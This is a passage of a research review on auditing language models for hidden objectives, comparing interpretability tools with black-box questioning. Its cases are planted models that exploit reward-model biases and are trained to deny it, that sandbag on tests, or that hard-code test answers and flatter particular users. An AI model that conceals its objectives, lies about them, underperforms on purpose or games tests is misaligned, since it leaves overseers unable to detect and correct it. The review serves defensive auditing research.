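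Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, and Boyer concluded that an agent seemed to need at least one of the two. We would expect this if both tools led to the same documents.

Boyer also notes that agents did far worse when the interpretability tools used data from all three parts of the model's training: the text with the invented documents, the examples of desired responses, and the reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the biases. The best set-up reached 44%, so the 13% presumably comes from this harder condition.

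Anthropic also developed the agent on this same game, so both figures may be higher than they would be on a game it wasn't tuned for. Each run took three to eight hours.

### What the sparse autoencoder had been trained on

The most informative comparison in the 2025 work varied the text used to train the sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise that agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents.

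This raises two concerns for them. One is that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated semantic search that retrieved the incriminating documents when the agent looked up features. The other is that an autoencoder may learn a concept only if its training text mentions the concept often and directly, so it could miss concepts that are rare in the text or that a model infers by combining many documents.

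These worries lead to different predictions about real audits. If features work as a search tool, they add little for an auditor who has the training data, and an auditor without it cannot build a suitable autoencoder. If the problem is coverage, a larger autoencoder trained on more varied text might succeed without the documents. The 2025 comparison fits either explanation.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a new version of the game that again tested generic training text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text unrelated to the planted flaw and placed it just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original paper, which a newer model might have seen in training. They gave the auditing agents different sets of tools and all, some or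 none of the training data.

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. The agents reported features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the root cause, which was that the model exploited the errors of reward models. This fits the coverage explanation, since chocolate recipes are much more common in ordinary text than discussions of reward model bias.

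Plain search did well when the agents could search only the text containing the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Surprisingly, agents that could search all the training data did worse. They seemed to assume that a model's bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, and they mostly searched there.

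The agent already had most of the hypothesis when it made that first query for "reward model". Exploiting a reward model is a well-known fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have read about it in its own training. The planted objective was unknown to the auditors in that nobody had told them about it, but it was on the short list of things a well-informed auditor would try. A less familiar objective would be harder to find by search and would be a better test of unsupervised features.

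This rerun counts somewhat less against sparse autoencoders because it comes from a paper presenting a rival method, natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and did let agents win without any training data. The researchers therefore had less reason to get the best out of the sparse autoencoder. But they had also changed the grading to give more credit for evidence found inside the model, which should have helped features as well. The auditing model and its software also differed from those of 2025, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

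### The open replication

Anthropic did not release the original model, so outside researchers could not examine it. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a copy built on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same invented documents but replaced the later training stages with a simpler method, Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. They trained the model on 46 of the biases, held out five, and then trained it to resist attempts to make it confess.

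Before that last step, the model readily explained its behavior. When a user asked why it kept restating percentages as odds, it attributed the habit to biases in reward models and cited an Oxford study. Afterward, it said it found odds helpful. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude try to extract a confession in 100 conversations, sometimes with a list of the biases to ask about, and the confession rate fell to nearly zero after the last step.

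Two black-box tricks that had worked on the original model also failed. One has the model write the user's next message. The other gives the model the beginning of a text about an assistant with strange habits and has it complete the sentence that explains their cause. On the original model, the first trick revealed something about reward model bias in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At 11.4%, twenty independent samples have a 91% chance of containing at least one such clue, so an auditor could have got a strong hint from the original model without features or training data. The second trick requires control over the raw text that the model receives, which the fourth team may not have had.

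Sheshadri and colleagues then analyzed their copy with an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder from Goodfire that was not trained on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their preference data, and read through the 20 features with the highest totals.

One of them, feature 30277, was active in conversations at the points where the model put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films, encouraged users to vote, or arranged a contrast as a list. These habits have nothing in common except that the Oxford study mentions them. The feature was also active on the invented documents, including mentions of the study. Sheshadri and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had linked the habits to what it had read about reward models.

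An auditor who did not know the answer would have had more trouble with this feature. In the original Llama model, it is active mostly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. A label based on those examples would probably mention chemistry or technology. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and picked this feature out of 20 because it matched. They did not run an audit, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

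The feature could have helped an auditor who ignored its name and read the parts of the model's own responses where it was active. Those passages would show that film recommendations and decimal places have something in common, which is a step from the quirks towards the root cause. The auditor would still have to guess that the common factor was reward models.

The two tests with generic text gave different results. The Haiku autoencoder showed only individual biases, while the Llama autoencoder had a feature that covered many of them. The tests also used different models and autoencoders, and agents who did not know the planted objective examined the Haiku autoencoder, whereas researchers who knew it examined the Llama one. A fair test would give the Llama autoencoder to auditors who do not know the planted objective.

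### Concealment and confession

A small follow-up by an independent researcher used the same Llama model and a public sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. The replication's data includes 3,573 prompts, each with one response that hides the objective and one that admits it. The researcher averaged the activations over each response and tested every feature for a difference between the two kinds of response. With a Bonferroni-corrected p-value cut-off of 0.05/65,536 (about 0.00000076), 43 features differed significantly.

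One of those features is active on stock phrases in which a chatbot says what it was designed to do, and another on responses that praise the question and then avoid it. The difference in the stock-phrase feature was about eight times larger in the trained model than in ordinary Llama, and close to zero in versions saved before the training against confession. Half of the second feature's difference was already present in ordinary Llama, so part of it comes from the wording of the responses rather than anything the model learned about hiding.

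The analysis has some weaknesses. The researcher lists five examples of features that passed the cut-off, but one has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above it. All the differences vanished when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone. The researcher did not steer the model with the features, so it is unknown whether they play any part in the concealment.

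The larger limitation is that the search started from labelled pairs, and anyone who has 3,573 confessions already knows the objective. A researcher could use the same pairs to train a linear probe or to subtract the average activation on one side from the average on the other, and the follow-up did not compare features with either method. The follow-up describes how this model hides something, which is useful if other models hide things in the same way, but it is not evidence about whether features could have found the objective.

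It is also unclear whether the replicated model is hiding anything. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tests a method for getting models to admit such flaws, found that the model confessed to exploiting reward models 0% of the time in a simple baseline. But the model may not be lying when it denies having the objective, because it may be unable to describe it. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, asked both ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and the replicated model yes-or-no questions about training and reward models, and concluded that neither reports reliably on itself. If the model isn't lying, a probe trained to detect lies would correctly not flag the denial, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden objective.

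### A second blind audit

In another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag, or do worse on tests than they could, and another team had to detect those models. The detecting team did not use sparse autoencoders, because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The researchers examined some features afterwards and remained largely divided on whether the features would have helped.

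On the test questions, the most active feature in Llama 3.3 70B was one for explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model was not refusing anything. The feature was not among the top 20 on ordinary prompts. The detecting team might have taken this for evidence of sandbagging in a model they were auditing, but it came from the standard version of Llama, so it would have been a false alarm. In a model called Cedar, another feature was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging and was not among the most active.

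A false alarm is less harmful in a game where auditors can check each suggestion, for example by searching the training data for documents about failing tests on purpose. But auditors would most want features when they have nothing to check suggestions against, and a false alarm is more harmful then.

### How the flaw got into the model

All of these games used models with planted flaws, and how a flaw is planted affects how easy it is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares models that show the same quirk equally strongly but acquired it through different kinds of training. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, were much better at finding the quirk in some of these models than in others. The pattern also changed between quirks, interpretability methods and types of model, so a result on one model organism doesn't reliably predict the result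 on another.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how well tools help an agent predict a model's behaviour, raises the same concern about real flaws. Developers used narrow training to give models these behaviours, and nobody yet knows whether a tool that helps with them also helps with behaviour that arises on its own.

In Anthropic's game, this concern applies to search at least as much as to features. The researchers planted the objective by training the model on documents that explained it. A model that learned to exploit its reward model by trial and error would have no Oxford study in its training data. Semantic search could still find examples of chocolate in recipes, but no passage explaining why they were there.

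## Can methods that describe activations in words find what fixed features miss?

When Anthropic reran the auditing game in 2026, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders and probes can express only a fixed set of concepts. A natural language autoencoder writes sentences, which can combine ordinary words into an idea that no single feature represents, such as "the model knows that reward models like chocolate". These sentences can also be false, and the training does little to prevent that.

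### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made each natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of the numbers that would normally represent one of the words. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages of English. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the passages without access to the activation, and a learned linear step converts its internal state into an estimate of the activation.

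Training rewards the pair for a close estimate. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.93. They report results as the fraction of variance explained:

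FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing h̄.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its error changes smoothly with its weights, so the training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust each one. The verbalizer cannot learn this way because its weights affect the error only through the words it picks, and it cannot pick a word halfway between "rabbit" and "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, training makes the third more likely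 and the first less likely.

The loss doesn't require readable English. When the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Some early runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers solved this with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style learned in the warm start.

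The two copies might still develop a private code, in which the wording means something to the reconstructor that a human reader would miss. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found private codes in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, so the check is worth repeating for each new NLA.

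Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are connected to what the model does next. In Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break in the couplet about the starving rabbit mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text changed nothing in Opus 4.6, but it did work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

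### The planted objective without the training data

For the auditing game, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on generic text that did not include the invented Oxford documents. It reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the audited model's training data found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. At these rates, the chance of at least one success in five independent runs would be 47% to 56% with the NLA and at most 14% without it, though someone would still have to recognise the correct report.

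When the agent succeeded, it typically got the model to show a quirk, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and read the NLA's descriptions of activations throughout the reply. Some described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. These appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, where Lindsey and colleagues had often seen related features.

The NLA also improved results for agents that could search all the training data, but not for those that could search only the text containing the invented documents. Plain search already worked well for the second group, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction for them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, but it helped them connect quirks they had already noticed to their causes.

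The result depended on the choice of layer. Earlier work on this organism had pointed to a layer just before the midpoint, and both the successful NLA and the sparse autoencoder read that layer. Descriptions from an NLA that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The most obvious choice would be the two-thirds depth, which the researchers used for the NLAs in their general evaluations, and it would have missed the root cause here. Training NLAs for several layers would reduce this risk but multiply the compute required.

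The published win rates also depend partly on how readily the grader accepts the NLA's sentences as evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 marked each report as a win if it established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that the 2025 grading instructions gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to count it. They graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them, and then kept the instructions fixed for all the runs. The clause is reasonable, since the old wording favoured agents that had found a document. But it also counts internal evidence in which the model labels its own behaviour as reward model bias, and an NLA produces that kind of sentence. A sparse autoencoder could get the same credit only if it had a suitable feature.

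A small outside test, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, suggests that the choice of tokens matters too. It applied the released NLA for Llama 3.3 70B to 84 models with planted behaviours and gave the descriptions to a classifier that already had the list of behaviours. In tests on a single exchange, descriptions of the activations that the reconstructor rebuilt worst scored 0.40. On models trained using KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad, not to confess, that score fell to zero, and descriptions of randomly chosen tokens lost 93% of theirs. The test had only five runs per model, and it did not measure discovery because the classifier was given the possible answers.

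### Which claims to believe

An NLA's descriptions often include details that are not in the text. In the rabbit example, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. To measure them, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check the claims against the text.

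*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA's claims were right 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of the text, 28% when they named a person, place or other entity, and 24% when they gave a specific detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly described the subject but also named a source the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

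The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each document and counted how often each claim in the final description had appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens, and try to confirm it by another method.

Both rules come from claims about the input text, which can be checked by reading the text. Nobody has shown that the rules also hold for claims about what the model plans or believes. A repeated claim might also be wrong, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, which could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake at each one.

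The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the writing got worse. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so further training might be expected to remove false claims, but the difference in damage was noisy.

### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. In their example, a description lists the apologetic words that activate a state and also explains that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The list may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right vector. The explanation is a claim about what the state does, but the loss rewards it only if its wording moves the estimate closer to the target, so a false claim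 with similar wording could earn the same reward. They contrast this with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for Texas with features for California and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation being tested in that experiment had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

Two experiments support the argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes NLAs trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One of them had a warm start on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the NLA with a normal warm start, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even with the normal warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

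Part of the explanation is that most of the FVE comes from the last passage of a description, which concerns the final token. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to make up everything else, and an NLA trained on the last passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning did remove text that was merely useless. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training steps. The model and the training set were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61, which also shows that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy.

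*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether the reconstructor can distinguish a true description from a false one. Each candidate description was converted into a vector and compared with the real activation. The true description was closer than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative changed only one claim, the true description was closer 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so it may be no better than chance. The "true" description was also the verbalizer's own, so it could contain errors.

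To improve the verbalizer, Denamganaï recommends training it to choose between true and false descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a related method, preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. Both methods require some way to decide which description is true. This is easy for claims about the text, but for claims about a hidden motive, it is the problem the verbalizer was meant to solve.

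### Methods that answer questions

An activation oracle also turns activations into words, but only in answer to a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. The oracle learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive, to answer questions about instructions a chatbot had received, and to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training took 90 GPU hours for Llama 3.3 70B, while the reinforcement learning stage alone of an NLA for the smaller Gemma-3-27B took about 576 GPU hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs).

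Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that hide information. In the Taboo test, a model based on Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden encoded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. The researchers worded each question two ways and kept the version that worked better on separate validation prompts.

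An oracle saves a lot of work because, unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples of the concept. But someone who asks an oracle for the secret word must already suspect that there is one. If the model flattered users and had no secret word, the oracle would still give an answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when they are unsure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

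An open question relies less on a prior idea. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and asked only, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent that read the answers got an average grade of 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the training data, such as risky financial advice. This matched the activation-difference method of Minder and colleagues. So an oracle can suggest hypotheses, although here it also needed a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

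A third method combines question answering with a dictionary of concepts. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder that reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder that answers questions using only those concepts. They first trained the two together to predict the next words of web pages from the activations of the preceding words, then trained the decoder further on questions and answers. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pick concepts useful for many questions. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which sets out the thinking behind the method, argues for a short list of concepts mainly because people can inspect it.

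This makes it possible to check a surprising answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, and it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal or formal contexts. But that description begins with tokens like a full stop, and a concept that responds to full stops may be active on almost anything. The evidence would be stronger if the concept stayed inactive when the model answered harmless requests. The question may also have suggested the answer, since a company worried about itself would worry about liability.

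The approach has some of the same limits as the older tools. The decoder can use only the concepts in the dictionary. In one test, Huang and colleagues more than tripled its success by letting it read the full activations. When they planted a known concept in the activations, an ordinary sparse autoencoder was better than their encoder at producing a directly relevant feature.

| Method | What the user supplies | What the method produces | Fixed list of concepts? |
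|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A concept and labelled examples | A score | Yes, a single concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | Active features that need names | Yes |
| Predictive concept decoder | A question | An answer and the concepts behind it | Yes |
| Activation oracle | A question, which may be open | An answer | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | Nothing | Several passages of text | No |

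### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A language model that describes activations can also answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined the method on which activation oracles are based. One standard test gives the describing model an activation from a text about a country, such as the United States, and asks for the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same model the text and the question without any activation. Averaged over six such tasks, it was right 64% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, exactly as often as the model with activations. On a Mistral model, it was right 68% of the time without activations and 61% with them. When the describing model knew things that the model under study did not, it often answered from its own knowledge.

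The auditing game is open to the same doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the audited model itself, so the verbalizer started with what that model had learned from the Oxford documents. When it mentioned reward model bias beside a chocolate recipe, the idea might have come from the activation, or the verbalizer might have added it from memory to an activation that contained only chocolate. Either source could tell an auditor what the model has learned, because the memory is the model's own. But only an idea that came from the activation would show that the model was representing reward models as it wrote the recipe. The sparse autoencoder had no such memory, so training both tools on generic text did not make the comparison entirely even. A verbalizer built from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not trained on the invented documents, would help show where the idea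 came from.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues come close to that control. They applied released NLAs for four ordinary open models to Taboo versions of those models, 20 for each. For the same prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions contained the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The verbalizers had never learned the secrets, so the words must have come from the activations. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor could read them before the model responded.

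They also showed that adding and subtracting vectors changes the descriptions in the expected way. For analogies such as king − man + woman, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. The NLAs were less successful on models fine-tuned on harmful advice, where they beat a black-box baseline but did worse than the best methods for comparing two models. In the Taboo test, a description counted as a success if the secret word appeared anywhere in it, so an auditor who didn't know the word would still have had to pick it out from the others.

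Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on oracles. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as someone's favourite food, and gave an oracle only the activations for the sentence "My name is" followed by the person's name. The oracle came from the model before fine-tuning, so it had not been trained on the facts. It answered about 14% of the questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activations can therefore give an oracle information it did not already have, but the oracle fails to recover much of it.

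### Is an unprompted description better evidence?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. In their example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, and the NLA's descriptions had already referred to the user as a Russian speaker. They find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to discover this. If they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was a Russian speaker, it could have said yes just because the question made that answer plausible.

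Evidence is stronger the more often it appears when a hypothesis is true compared with when it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in 100 exploits its reward model. An oracle asked directly about this answers yes for 90% of the models that do and 30% of those that don't, so a yes raises the probability from 1% to about 3%. A verbalizer mentions reward model bias for only 40% of the models that do but just 0.5% of those that don't, so a mention raises the probability from 1% to about 45%. A less sensitive method can therefore give much stronger evidence if it has few false positives.

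The advantage shrinks as the auditor reads more. If an innocent model produces a false mention in 0.5% of descriptions, an auditor who reads 200 has a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), so a single mention is then very weak evidence of guilt. Repeated mentions are still informative, because a guilty model would produce about 80 in 200 and an innocent one about one. This supports the rule of trusting repeated claims, if the errors are reasonably independent.

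False mentions are also more likely for some subjects than others, because the verbalizer's mistakes tend to fit the theme of the text. It is most likely to invent a motive that would be plausible in the context. Some prompts in the auditing game were direct questions, such as "What is your hidden goal?" The verbalizer didn't receive the question, but it did receive activations from a conversation about hidden goals, which might have prompted it to mention one. The evidence is stronger when the activations come from replies to ordinary requests, such as one for an omelette recipe, and when a description names the Oxford study, which a verbalizer that had never read about it would be very unlikely to guess.

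The strength of the audit's evidence therefore depends on how often an NLA for an ordinary model mentions reward model bias, which can be measured. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured something comparable in the Russian case, and mentions of unrelated foreign languages stayed near zero. The auditing game would need the same measurement for agents as well as descriptions. An agent without the training data has no document to confirm what it reads in the NLA's text, and Šekrst and Geld note that there may be no independent check at all for a real hidden objective. The agents in the game were right to believe the descriptions because somebody had planted the flaw. Running the same agents on an unmodified Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting how often they reported a flaw would show how far to trust them when nobody knows the answer.

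## Do interpretability tools beat plain questioning across many planted behaviours?

The hidden-objective game compared tools on one model with one planted flaw, so a tool could do well just because it suited that flaw. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, compares tools across 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. An investigator agent audits every model with different sets of tools, and its success rate shows what each tool adds to ordinary conversation.

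### The models and the investigator

Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply, while others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data.

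Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed it in PRISM-4. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the team trained them to stop, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only evasive replies, while KTO, which worked better, also shows it confessions marked as bad. In the version of the benchmark described in March 2026, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after KTO.

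The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the audited model and change that model's standing instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten captures the planted behaviour. It audits each model 16 times in each configuration, so each configuration's score is based on 896 audits.

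The scoring is generous, since the agent gets ten guesses and knows that the model has a planted behaviour. All 56 models have one, so the benchmark can't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

### What the tools added

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts by an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
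| User sampling, with prompts by an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts by an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with prompts by the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and each takes the model out of its usual role. Text completion has it continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. These tools gave no improvement over chat alone when the agent had to write the prompts itself. In the successful versions, the agent gave a hint to an auxiliary model, which wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool returned all the answers at once. That change alone improved results by 17 to 23 percentage points.

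People also helped the auxiliary model by writing instructions that listed kinds of prompts that tend to work and explained that the planted behaviour related to general concerns about AI safety. Plain questioning therefore did well here only after people had put effort into automating it.

The five white-box tools were a list of active sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows the words a model is leaning towards partway through its layers. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the audited model:

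| Planted with | Trained not to confess with | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Roughly equal, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Over all four kinds of model, the white-box tools' average effect is about zero. That average includes honesty steering, which did far worse than the rest. The other four tools score about 38% or 39% (calculated from the published averages), roughly three points above chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the strongest of the four, while features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

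The black-box tools' lead also varies with how the models were trained. Text completion succeeded on 86.6% of audits of document-trained models after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's flaw may write another one like them when asked to continue a document. As in the hidden-objective game, the advantage may depend on training documents about the flaw, which most real flaws would not have. On conversation-trained models with KTO, the hardest kind, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

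### Two cases

The strongest evidence for features comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the document-trained version with supervised fine-tuning, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the list of features. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, although nobody had asked the model about policy. The agent then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. Defenders of unsupervised methods expect discovery to work this way.

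However, other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of prefilling and text completion with an auxiliary model. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, including the filter that decides which features the agent reads. And they picked this case from a large set of results. If the features made no difference, chance would still divide the nine successes in 32 runs at least this strongly in the tool's favour in about one of every 130 comparisons, and there were 56 comparisons for this tool alone. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the features were clearly relevant to the behaviour, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

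The other case is a model that cheats on programming problems. When a problem is impossible, it writes code that returns the expected answers to the known tests and presents this as a complete solution. The feature list included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is the right area, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not give the model an impossible problem. A hidden behaviour is more like a rule for what the model does when a topic comes up, and an investigator still has to guess that rule because a feature usually names only the topic.

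None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. User sampling with an auxiliary model raised the agent's success to 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, where both versions used supervised fine-tuning. When the audited model wrote the user's side of a conversation, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then asked the same questions while claiming to work at different AI companies, and the favouritism became obvious. So a black-box tool can also reveal a concept the auditor hadn't thought of.

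### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by running it on a fixed set of prompts and having a language model judge whether the output contained useful evidence. Tools that passed this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never called the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

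Other tools drew the agent away from questioning the model. Petri is an automated auditing tool that expands short scenario descriptions into long test conversations. Its standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model directly about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used some of those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped agents find the model that defers to users, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. But they found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone.

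In the remaining cases, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model, for example, grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

The gap is probably smaller than these examples suggest, because in one of the tests without the agent, the judge knew the planted behaviour. A feature about programming contests is an obvious clue to someone who already knows that the model cheats on impossible programming problems, but to anyone else it is one entry on a long list. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran a version in which a language model had to guess the behaviour from the tool's output alone, which is a fairer measure of what an auditor can learn from a list of features.

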